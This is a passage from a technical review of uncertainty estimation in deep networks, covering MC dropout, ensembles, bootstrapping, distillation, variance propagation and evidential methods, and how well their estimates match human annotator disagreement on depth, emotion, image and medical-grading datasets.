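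ConOR uses a softmax to give each bin a probability, then adds these up to get the cumulative probability at each boundary. The loss is the sum of the binary cross-entropies for whether the true distance lies above or below each boundary. The formula in the paper has 1 − log P where it should have log(1 − P), presumably a misprint, since the printed loss would have no lower bound. The mean of the distribution is the predicted distance, and its variance is the estimate of data noise. The bins have known positions in metres, so the variance can be computed without assigning arbitrary numbers to them.

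The method improves on an older ordinal network that made each yes-or-no prediction independently. Such a network can give a probability of 0.40 that a point lies within 10 metres and 0.35 that it lies within 12, which implies a probability of −0.05 for the distances in between. The newer method cannot produce this error because it adds up softmax probabilities, which are never negative.

Hu and colleagues estimated model uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means retraining the network on altered versions of the data. They tried two methods with 20 networks each. The wild bootstrap replaces each label with the original prediction plus its error multiplied by a random number. The multiplier bootstrap keeps the labels but gives each one a random weight in the loss. They took the variance of the 20 predicted means as the model variance and added it to the variance of the predicted distribution,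 as Kendall and Gal did with dropout passes.

To save time, each of the 20 networks started from the trained original and was trained for only two more epochs. Together they still add 40 epochs to the original ten, a 400% increase, far more than the 33% reported for the ultrasound network.

They trained on 23,488 outdoor images and about 50,000 indoor ones. To evaluate the uncertainty, they removed the most uncertain pixels 1% at a time and measured the error on the rest. The score is the area between this error curve and the one for a perfect ordering, so lower is better. The table gives the scores based on root mean squared error.

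| Source of the uncertainty | Outdoor | Indoor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distribution alone | 0.097 | 0.305 |
| With MC dropout | 0.104 | 0.305 |
| With a deep ensemble | 0.096 | 0.303 |
| With the wild bootstrap | 0.095 | 0.297 |
| With the multiplier bootstrap | 0.094 | 0.297 |

The distribution from one pass was almost as good alone as in any combination. Adding bootstrapping improved the score by 3% both outdoors and indoors, while adding MC dropout made it 7% worse outdoors and left it unchanged indoors. Two other error measures gave similar results. Hu and colleagues concluded that MC dropout did not estimate the model variance correctly. However, the differences are small and have no margins of error, and another dropout rate might have changed the result.

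Hu and colleagues attribute the small contribution of model variance to the large training sets, which leave little uncertainty about the network. The result might be different with a few hundred training images. But model variance on its own ranked the errors nearly as well as the predicted distribution did, with scores of 0.101 to 0.103 outdoors, so the two kinds of variance were largely high at the same pixels. The score depends only on how the pixels are ordered, so it can't show whether either variance is the right size.

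They also tested MC dropout with a Gaussian output, which the ultrasound comparison did not include. Outdoors, its typical distance error was 3.34 metres, compared with 3.06 metres for a single pass of the Gaussian network. Its uncertainty score based on that error also worsened, from 0.103 to 0.111, but the score based on relative error improved from 0.259 to 0.216. A deep ensemble with the same output reduced the typical error to 2.90 metres. ConOR had the lowest error, 2.71 metres, with one network and one pass.

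The earlier paper *Inferring Distributions Over Depth from a Single Image* (2019) also compared a Gaussian output with a distribution built from yes-or-no questions, using the same indoor dataset. Adding MC dropout significantly improved the indoor results for both. This improvement and the mixed results for the Gaussian network make it doubtful that dropout passes generally harm a network that predicts a distribution. Their effect has to be measured for each network and dropout rate. Neither experiment tests whether a predicted spread matches disagreement between people, because the depth labels come from sensors.

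## Do the estimates match human disagreement?

Researchers can check a predicted spread by having several people label each input and comparing the spread of their labels with the estimate. If ten cardiologists split five to five over one recording and nine to one over another, a good estimate of data noise should be higher for the first recording. Most studies report the match as Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked, not on the sizes of the estimates. It is 1 if ranking the inputs by human disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by the model's estimates, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

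The regraded ultrasound recordings would allow this test, but Liao and colleagues did not run it. The evidence comes from other datasets, most of which have unordered classes such as objects, digits or emotions. Datasets with unordered classes can show whether a model identifies inputs that people label differently, but not whether it distinguishes disagreement between neighbouring grades from disagreement between distant ones.

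### What a split vote can mean

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, list several causes of disagreement. The image may be noisy or partly hidden, or it may fit two categories. Annotators may also read the instructions differently, have different background knowledge or find two categories hard to tell apart, and some votes are careless.

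*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example of an online comment that quotes and condemns insults to women. Three people rated it "not offensive" and two rated it "offensive". The text is fairly clear, but some raters may have reacted to the quoted words and others to the writer's intent. A model given each rater's standard might predict the ratings well.

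*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) nevertheless treats inconsistency among experts as a direct reflection of irreducible ambiguity. For a network that sees only the image, differences between experts are noise, whatever their cause. The votes are a fair test of whether the network predicts how graders' votes would spread, but a weaker test of whether the image itself is ambiguous, because better instructions might remove some of the disagreement.

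A small panel, like a pair of gradings, also gives a noisy measurement of disagreement. If 90% of graders would call a recording Fair, three graders agree unanimously 73% of the time and ten graders 35% of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) examines how many annotators a model needs to learn from, on a three-class language task. Three annotators per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 51% of the possible improvement in the correlation between predicted and human entropy. Twenty annotators gave about 89% of the possible improvement in that correlation. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little gain beyond 20 annotators when estimating how polarized their opinions are. Many datasets in this field have ten or fewer.

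### Eight networks that agree where people split

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classifiers with human votes on two datasets. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and FER+ contains faces with eight possible expressions. In the table, human disagreement is the entropy of the votes.

| | Objects (CIFAR-10H) | Faces (FER+) |
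|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 3,572 |
| Votes per image | About 51 | Up to 10 |
| Correlation with one network's entropy | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Correlation with the average entropy of all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with disagreement among the eight predicted classes | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Images on which people split | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| Images on which people split but all eight networks agreed | 50.4% | 33.5% |

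Singh and Pakrashi call the images in the last row a critical failure, because the networks are confident where people see ambiguity. But the 50.4% is weak evidence of that, since a single dissenting vote among 51 counts as a split. If every image were unambiguous and each voter pressed the wrong button 2% of the time, 64% of the images would have at least one dissenting vote, which is about the share observed. Most of the disputed object images also have a vote entropy well below the average of 0.075 (on a scale from 0 to 1). One dissenter gives 0.042 and two who choose the same class give 0.072, so most of these images probably had a single dissenter. The majority of the networks misclassified only eight of the 5,044 images in this group.

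The faces are better evidence of real disagreement, since a 2% error rate would split the votes on only 18% of images with ten votes each. Even for the faces, the networks can all choose the same label while predicting the human split perfectly. If 70% of people see surprise in a face and 30% see fear, eight networks that each predict exactly 70% and 30% would all choose surprise.

The correlations do not have this problem, because they use the full predicted probabilities. They show that the networks' uncertainty captures some of the human disagreement but misses much of it. People disagreed only moderately less on images with confident predictions. Among images with an average confidence above 0.95, the mean human entropy was 24% lower than in the whole dataset for objects and 37% lower for faces.

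The training labels may account for part of the mismatch. The object networks learned from one label per image, and the face networks from the majority vote. If a group of similar faces all receive seven votes for surprise and three for fear, the majority label is surprise every time, so the prediction that best fits the labels is 100% surprise. Training on one randomly drawn vote per face would have preserved the 30% for fear. Majority labels still carry some information about disagreement, because when the votes are nearly even, the majority emotion varies among similar faces.

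Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, used the same collection of faces and found that one pass through a network trained on the vote distributions predicted human disagreement about as well as an ensemble of five networks trained on majority labels. The single network's correlation with disagreement was 0.671. The ensemble's was 0.657, using its average entropy, which measures the data part of its uncertainty. Both correlations are higher than those of Singh and Pakrashi, although the studies used different networks and Inoshita and Ueno measured disagreement by the share of votes outside the majority.

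### Repeated passes on 28 emotions

An earlier study, Inoshita and Ueno's *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), compared one pass, MC dropout and an ensemble on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that three to five people had labelled with 28 emotions. It also included a more elaborate way to sample weights, which repeatedly raises and lowers the training step size, adds random noise near the end of each cycle and saves several sets of weights there. The final prediction averages 30 such sets.

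They measured the distance between each prediction and the annotators' votes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 1 bit. They also averaged the data part of the uncertainty for each emotion and correlated it with how often people disagreed about that emotion. In the table, "soft" means training on all the votes and "hard" means training on the majority label.

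| Method | Distance, soft | Distance after rescaling, soft | Correlation by emotion, soft | Correlation by emotion, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| MC dropout, 20 passes | 0.538 | 0.479 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.528 | 0.470 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Weight sampler, 30 samples | 0.490 | 0.528 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Before rescaling, MC dropout was no closer to the votes than a single pass, and the ensemble was only slightly closer. The weight sampler was clearly closest, but its lead depended on how sharp the predictions were. Rescaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on held-out labels, sharpened the first three methods' predictions and flattened the sampler's, and the sampler went from closest to the votes to farthest. The sampler also had a much higher KL divergence from the votes, at 2.33 compared with 1.51 to 1.54 for the other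 methods. The paper says this ordering matches the Jensen–Shannon result, but lower is better on both measures, so the ordering is reversed. When both learned from hard labels, the sampler was farther from the votes than the ensemble on the 1,544 comments that the dataset's creators sent to extra annotators because the first three disagreed.

With so few votes, even a perfect prediction would have a high average distance from the observed vote distribution. If each vote is equally likely to go to either of two emotions, the distribution of three votes will differ from the true probabilities by 0.09 on average.

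The correlations by emotion are higher with hard labels for every method, although training on all the votes was expected to improve the match. The distances before rescaling were also shorter with hard labels for the first three methods, at 0.516 to 0.524. But each correlation covers only about 23 emotions. The 95% interval for the sampler runs from 0.10 to 0.78 with soft labels and from 0.14 to 0.84 with hard labels, and its correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.42 on the test set. The correlations also describe only which emotions are contested in general, so a model could rank the emotions well and still be unable to find the contested comments within each one.

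All four methods used the same fixed language model and varied only the last layer, which has 21,532 of about 125 million parameters. The experiment gives no reason to expect that dropout in that layer alone brings predictions closer to human votes, but dropout throughout the network might behave differently.

### Disagreement as a training target

A network can also learn to predict disagreement directly. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) did this for restaurant reviews in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their model first scores four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) and uses the scores to predict the reviewer's overall sentiment. Five output modules score the concepts, and the variance between them is the estimate of model uncertainty. A separate output estimates the data noise. Mukherjee and colleagues trained this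 output in several ways and measured its correlation with human uncertainty.

| Source of the data-noise estimate | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Trained on the annotators' responses | 0.785 |
| Spread trained with a likelihood, without those responses | 0.523 |
| Trained on entropy, without those responses | 0.412 |
| Proxy, with no separate training | 0.356 |

The second row is the closest to PDF-Prob, which also learns a spread through the likelihood without seeing any disagreement. The second row's score of 0.523 is well above those of MC dropout with 50 passes (0.312) and an ensemble of five (0.345). Switching to real annotator responses added another 0.26. The correlation between model uncertainty and the model's errors stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 in all four cases, so the choice of target for the data noise hardly affected the estimate of model uncertainty.

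But Mukherjee and colleagues measured disagreement in an unusual way, as the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for a concept. This measure is highest when every annotator answers "unknown", even though they then agree completely. About three quarters of the answers for noise were "unknown", probably because many reviews do not mention noise. The trained output may largely have learned to recognize whether a review mentions a topic, which is much easier than predicting a split opinion. On two datasets without this answer option, the best correlations were 0.198 for emotions and 0.463 for hate speech, far below 0.785. Training on human responses still helped, since MC dropout reached only 0.089 and 0.234.

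Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether the votes have to come from people. They collected new labels for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and for a set of artificial images that blend two digits and have label distributions from an existing classifier. For each image, about six people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The most popular human label differed from the original one for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the artificial images.

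They then trained small networks on the original labels, the human majority label or the full human distribution. The last two have the same most likely digit, so comparing them isolates the value of the spread in human labels. The table gives the KL divergence between the human distribution and the predictions of LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, for new images on which people disagreed.

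| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Artificial digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Full human distribution | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Correcting the most likely digit helped, and including the spread of human answers improved the match much further. On images where people agreed, human distributions and human majorities gave LeNet almost the same divergence. The classifier's distributions also spread probability over several digits, but they were a poor substitute for human ones. In a network with two hidden layers, the correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 after training on human distributions, −0.38 after training on human majorities and −0.10 after training on the classifier's distributions. These correlations come from the training images, so the first is partly due to the network having already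 seen those people's answers. The divergences in the table are stronger evidence because they come from new images.

Six labels per image were enough here, although *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* recommends about 20 for ranking by entropy. The difference may come from the tasks and from the richer answers that Pavlovic and colleagues collected, since each person could mark several digits as possible. They warn that results on simple digits may not hold for medical images.

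### Ratings with a natural order

Zhang and Çöltekin provide a closer parallel to the ultrasound grades. They predicted how much people's ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic texts would vary. One network predicted the variance directly. Others predicted the share of raters who would choose each point on the scale, and the researchers calculated the variance from those shares. Each prediction needed one forward pass.

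| Texts | Points on the scale | Average raters per text | Correlation, direct variance | Correlation, predicted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 11 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.31 |

The range in the last column covers four losses, including KL divergence and a loss based on cumulative probabilities. The choice of loss made little difference to the ranking. A simpler network that predicted only whether a rating would fall in the upper part of the scale reached 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29. Most of the success therefore seems to come from predicting roughly where a text falls on the scale, since raters have more room to disagree about texts near the middle.

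Noise in the human variances lowers all these correlations. The Gaussian formula used for dropout passes gives a typical error in the variance of 71% with five ratings and 45% with eleven. The hate speech data had the most raters and the highest correlations, which fits this explanation, but the datasets also differed in their texts and scales.

Zhang and Çöltekin also looked for texts that divide raters into opposing camps. Their index is

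opposition = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

This measure equals 1 if half the raters choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 if at least one end receives no ratings. The networks often underestimated it for the most divided texts. This cannot be due to a restriction to single-peaked curves like CDF-Prob's, because the networks could predict two peaks. A network that cannot distinguish a divisive text from similar but less divisive ones will predict an average for all of them, which is too low for the most divisive. A grading network could fail in the same way on recordings that split cardiologists between Poor and Excellent, even if it can predict a distribution of any shape.

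### Whether the two estimates separate

If the data part of an estimate reflects human disagreement and the model part reflects ignorance, the two should sometimes differ. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (NeurIPS 2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh found that they rarely did. They tested twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including MC dropout and ensembles, on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. When they split the entropy into the two parts, the rank correlation between them was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, so images with high estimated data noise tended to have high estimated model uncertainty.

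Some correlation between the two parts of the uncertainty is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network trains on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The entropy formula may also contribute, because its two parts add up to the total and must both be small when the averaged prediction is nearly certain, as it is for most easy images.

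They also compared 18 methods with human votes on ImageNet. Almost all the methods' estimates had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the votes, including those from MC dropout and from an ordinary network with one pass. For the methods with repeated passes, the researchers had chosen the best of fourteen ways to turn the outputs into one number, so the comparison, if anything, favors MC dropout. The exception was a method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. It had almost no correlation with human disagreement, which is desirable in a measure of model uncertainty. Its correlation with the ordinary network's estimate was only 0.15.

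Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, question how to interpret the high correlations. They point out that the true quantities may themselves be strongly correlated, for example if a network makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs. Two accurate estimates would then be strongly correlated as well.

Mucsányi also co-authored a follow-up, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), which measures the true correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues generated artificial numerical labels for the inputs of 13 real datasets, so that they knew both kinds of uncertainty exactly. The true values had an average correlation of 0.42. The estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with MC dropout and 0.36 with an ensemble, so neither was far off. Wizgall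 and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested.

That conclusion depends on what counts as model uncertainty. The true correlation is 0.42 if model uncertainty means the variance among the functions that remain plausible after seeing the data, but only about 0.26 if it also includes the error of the network in use. Under the second definition, MC dropout's 0.50 is clearly too high. The follow-up also covers only numerical predictions, for which a network can estimate the data noise with a separate output. The variances in such a network have no shared upper limit like a classifier's total entropy, so the result does not overturn the finding on ImageNet.

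Results from applications vary just as widely. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty, yet the rank correlation between the estimates reached 0.91 in one model. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 for a system that tracks objects in video. A low correlation does not show that either estimate is right, since two independent sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. In the tests by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation did not give the most accurate estimates.

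In a study of faces, Inoshita and Ueno found only weak separation between the model and data parts of their ensemble's uncertainty. The model part had a correlation of 0.586 with human disagreement, compared with 0.657 for the data part. When they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, the model part distinguished corrupted from clean images with an average AUC of 0.599, compared with 0.587 for the data part. The single network trained on votes had matched the human votes best, but its AUC was 0.526, close to guessing.

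Inoshita and Ueno wanted to reject corrupted images and keep ambiguous faces for a person to look at. When a threshold on the ensemble's model uncertainty rejected 70% of the corrupted images, the system kept 18.0% of the ambiguous faces. Random rejection at the same rate would have kept 30%. The threshold did worse than chance because model uncertainty was usually higher for ambiguous clean faces than for corrupted images. Inoshita and Ueno compare the 18.0% with the 9.8% kept by a threshold on one network's confidence, and present the difference as an advantage of separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

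Repeated labels can be used to test the estimate of model uncertainty more directly. Paplhám and colleagues use them to calculate regret, the extra loss a prediction has over the best possible prediction. With cross-entropy loss, the regret is the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution to the prediction. If annotators split evenly between Fair and Good and the network predicts 90% and 10%, the data noise is 0.69 and the regret is 0.51. A good estimate of model uncertainty should be high for such a recording, even if the recording looks like the training data.

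A comparison of fourteen methods used datasets with repeated labels, including photographs with several guesses of each person's age. The tests included identifying regret, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next, and some methods that ranked near the top on one test ranked near the bottom on another. So even if the variation between dropout passes is good at detecting recordings from a new ultrasound machine, it may not identify badly estimated grade distributions. To test whether it does, a hospital would need recordings that have each been graded several times, with enough gradings that chance differences between graders aren't mistaken for the network's errors.

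## Model uncertainty without repeated passes

Distillation, variance propagation and evidential training can each provide an estimate of model uncertainty from a single forward pass. In distillation, a network learns the estimate from another network's dropout passes. In variance propagation, software calculates it from the weights and the dropout rate. In evidential training, a network is meant to learn it from the ordinary labels.

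### Copying the dropout passes into one network

For distillation, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, used an MC dropout network as the teacher. The student has the same layers without dropout and outputs a mean and a spread, as PDF-Prob does. For each training image the teacher makes five passes with different masks, and the student trains on the likelihood of the five outputs. If z is one of those outputs, μ the student's mean and s its standard deviation, the loss for a numerical prediction is

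loss = √2 |z − μ| ÷ s + ln s

This is the negative logarithm of a Laplace density without its constant. If the teacher's passes give a recording scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the student minimizes the loss by predicting a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.17. This spread comes from the teacher's masks, and the cardiologist's grade has no direct effect on it. A second loss term compares the mean with the true label, because students trained only on the teacher's samples sometimes predicted poorly.

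A teacher may also predict data noise, as in Kendall and Gal's design. Shen, Zhang and colleagues then add random noise of the predicted size to the teacher's outputs. A student that predicts a number learns a single variance that combines this noise with the teacher's model uncertainty, so its user cannot tell how much comes from each.

For classification, the student predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each class's raw score. The method then draws 50 sets of scores from these Gaussians and applies the softmax to each set. This adds little time because only the last step is repeated.

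The table compares 50 teacher passes with one student pass. The first two tasks assign a class to every pixel, and the last two estimate distances. The ordering score, also used in the earlier depth experiment, is lower when the most uncertain pixels have the largest errors.

| Task | Accuracy or typical error | ECE | Ordering score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 90.6% → 90.7% | 0.004 → 0.002 | 0.0147 → 0.0160 | 1.6 → 0.078 |
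| Everyday objects | 83.4% → 85.1% | 0.063 → 0.059 | 0.0435 → 0.0382 | 0.51 → 0.028 |
| Indoor depth | 0.542 m → 0.540 m | 0.094 → 0.081 | 0.0601 → 0.0606 | 0.73 → 0.016 |
| Outdoor depth | 4.80 m → 4.75 m | 0.078 → 0.030 | 0.0070 → 0.0066 | 0.28 → 0.007 |

The student was 18 to 46 times as fast as the teacher, and it was at least as accurate and better calibrated on every task. It ordered the errors better on two tasks and worse on the other two. An older method that copies only the teacher's average prediction did worse than the teacher on every quality measure in both labelling tasks, so copying the spread seems to matter. The student needs a second training run, which on the street scenes added 80,000 steps to the teacher's 100,000.

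The student also needs images that the teacher has not memorized. A teacher's passes agree more closely on its own training images than on new ones, so a student trained on the same images learns too small a spread. Shen, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly changing the colours and brightness of the student's images. These changes improved the student's ECE on the street scenes from 0.0046 to 0.0029, compared with 0.0037 for its teacher, which in this case also predicted data noise.

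Even a student that matched the teacher perfectly would reproduce its faults. If a higher dropout rate triples the variation between the teacher's passes, the student learns the tripled value. If all the passes extrapolate to the same wrong grade, the student learns to predict that grade with certainty. An imperfect student adds errors of its own. For a recording from a new ultrasound machine, the teacher's passes might disagree widely, but the student was not trained on such images, so its spread, like its other outputs, is an extrapolation.

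In tests on unfamiliar images, the student did better than this argument suggests. When Shen, Zhang and colleagues left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training data, the student's uncertainty about them rose by a larger factor than the teacher's. Both networks did poorly on street scenes from other cities, but the student outperformed the teacher. Images from a new type of scanner might differ more from the training data than these images did. A hospital could reduce the risk by including ungraded recordings from the new machine in the distillation, since the teacher's passes need no human labels.

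### Calculating the variance layer by layer

Variance propagation approximates the variance that many dropout passes would show. It works on a network already trained with dropout and needs no second one. In *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) treat dropout as an error on each unit's output and follow that error through the layers, the way physicists combine measurement errors.

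If a unit has the output a and the dropout rate is r, switching the unit on and off at random gives a variance of r(1 − r)a². The next layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. If the inputs vary independently,

variance of the sum = Σ weight² × variance of the input

With a dropout rate of 0.2, outputs of 1 and 2 have variances of 0.16 and 0.64. A neuron that gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.3 receives a variance of 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.09 × 0.64 = 0.098. Further dropout layers act on inputs that already vary. appliedAI's *Sampling Free Epistemic Uncertainty Through Approximated Variance Propagation*, a set of slides, gives the rule for this case, where k is the probability that a unit stays on:

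variance of the sum = Σ weight² × k × [variance of the input + (1 − k) × (mean of the input)²]

Nonlinear layers require an approximation. The simplest treats the function as a straight line near the mean, which multiplies the variance by the square of the slope. This works badly near a bend. Suppose a ReLU unit's input follows a Gaussian across masks, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The straight-line rule gives an output variance of zero because the slope at −0.1 is zero. But over a third of the masks would make the input positive, and the exact standard deviation of the output is 0.14. Postels and colleagues use this exact calculation for large image networks.

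The linear rule also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but neurons that share inputs vary together. If two neurons each have a variance of 0.1 and always move together, their sum has a variance of 0.4 and their difference has none, but the rule gives 0.2 for both. A full covariance matrix Σ avoids this error, because a layer with weights W transforms it exactly into W Σ Wᵀ. But a layer with 100,000 units would need a matrix with 10 billion entries, so for images Postels and colleagues keep only the variances.

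The accuracy of this shortcut depends on where the dropout is. In a network for labelling street scenes, with the last dropout layer far from the output, the calculated variances were much too small. They differed from the variances sampled over 50 passes by an average of 94% of the sampled variance. Both methods still showed high uncertainty in similar places, mainly along the edges of objects, so the calculated variances could be used to rank pixels by uncertainty, but not as a model variance to add to the data variance. For a small network with dropout only before its last hidden layer, the calculation was exact.

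With full covariance matrices, the method gave new data nearly the same likelihood as MC dropout on most of nine standard regression datasets. It took 0.06 seconds, compared with 3.3 to 5.1 seconds for MC dropout, but MC dropout used 10,000 passes. If its time is proportional to the number of passes, 50 passes would have taken less than 0.03 seconds on these tiny networks. The saving matters more for large networks, where each pass is slow.

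Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, extended the method to modern image networks. It takes 2 to 3 times the computation of an ordinary pass. Their networks learn a Gaussian distribution for every weight instead of using dropout. The calculation uses exact formulas for the nonlinear units and a new rule for normalization layers, which rescale a layer's outputs by their standard deviation. That standard deviation changes from sample to sample, so the rule replaces it with one based on its expected square. Errors still accumulate with depth, so Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variance by a constant before key layers and fit the constants to held-out labels.

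This gave an accuracy of 88.1% and an ECE of 0.019 on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 87.5% and 0.020 for the average of four sampled networks. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the sampled networks received no such calibration and only four were used. Wieczorek and colleagues did not test dropout and left detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

For PDF-Prob, the calculated variance of f could serve as the model variance and g² as the data variance. But like distillation, the method can only be as informative as the distribution it approximates. Even an exactly calculated variance would still triple with a badly chosen dropout rate.

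### Evidence at each severity threshold

Evidential networks have no teacher and no random masks. El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, describe one for photographs of the retina, with five grades of diabetic eye disease. It asks at each of the four thresholds whether the disease is more severe. For each question the network outputs two non-negative numbers, the evidence for "no" and the evidence for "yes". Adding 1 to each gives the parameters a and b of a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability. The expected probability of "yes" is b ÷ (a + b), and

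variance of that probability = a × b ÷ [(a + b)² × (a + b + 1)]

| Evidence for no and yes | Beta parameters | Expected probability | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 20 and 20 | 21 and 21 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

Evidence of 20 and 20 gives an even chance that the disease is above the threshold, and so does evidence of 2 and 2. The first output represents that chance as well established, while the second means the true probability could be almost anything. The system adds up the parameters at each threshold and combines the totals into one uncertainty signal for the photograph. A low total means high uncertainty.

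Subtraction gives the class probabilities. If the probabilities of exceeding the four thresholds are 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10, the five grades have probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. But the formulas don't ensure that the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds fall from one threshold to the next, so a grade can get a negative probability, as in the older ordinal networks for depth.

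The training loss adds a penalty to a term that compares the prediction with the label. For that term, El Bellaj and colleagues suggest binary cross-entropy on the expected probability. The penalty is the KL divergence of the Beta distribution from a flat one, and it discourages unjustified evidence. The cross-entropy depends only on the expected probability, so it is 0.69 for both outputs in the table, whichever side of the threshold the grade is on. The penalty is 0.27 for evidence of 2 and 2 and 1.16 for 20 and 20, so for the same probability the loss is always lower with less evidence.

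If the network is flexible and the penalty weak, the best output for a threshold on which graders split evenly has almost no evidence. At a probability of 90%, the best output has evidence of about 0 and 8, the least that can produce that probability. The total evidence then depends only on how far the probability is from 50%. A photograph known to divide graders evenly would get the same output as one about which the training data provide no information, although the Beta distribution was supposed to distinguish the two.

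The system graded 87.6% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary threshold network and 82.3% for one with the new attention layer added. The evidence may not have caused this gain, because accuracy fell back to 82% or 83% when El Bellaj and colleagues removed the gradual introduction of the penalty, or either of two unrelated terms that keep the attention layer from concentrating on a few regions. They report that misclassified photographs tended to have higher uncertainty, but give no figures for this and no measure of calibration.

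### Evidence about the size of an error

Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, use evidence to judge a network that predicts numbers, such as ages. Their method, DIDO, leaves that network unchanged and trains an auxiliary one. It sorts the main network's squared errors on the training data into groups of equal size, from smallest to largest. The auxiliary network predicts the group for each input and outputs evidence for each one. These numbers, plus 1, define a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two classes. With K groups,

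uncertainty = K ÷ (K + total evidence)

With eight groups, uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence totals 72. The groups keep a few very large errors from dominating training. A separate output estimates data noise by predicting the ordinary spread of the errors.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty of an age-prediction system was higher for other images than for faces. The table gives the AUC.

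| Unfamiliar images | DIDO | Predicted spread | Ensemble | Dropout added after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

DIDO did best on the first two rows but was barely better than guessing on pets, where the predicted spread was much more useful. Yu and colleagues suggest that pets' faces share features with human ones, so the model assigns them evidence. DIDO's clearest success was in depth estimation. After training on outdoor scenes, it distinguished indoor scenes with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for an ensemble. An earlier evidential method scored 0.71 on the same depth test and 0.50, which is chance, on most of the age tests.

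### What single labels leave undetermined

These tests show that evidence can identify some unfamiliar images, but it is doubtful that evidence measures how much a network has learned. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) traces the difficulty to the training data. Each label is drawn from its image's label distribution, so a network can learn to predict that distribution from labels. But each image has only one true label distribution, and no dataset contains draws from a distribution over label distributions. The loss therefore has to score a predicted distribution over label distributions using a single label.

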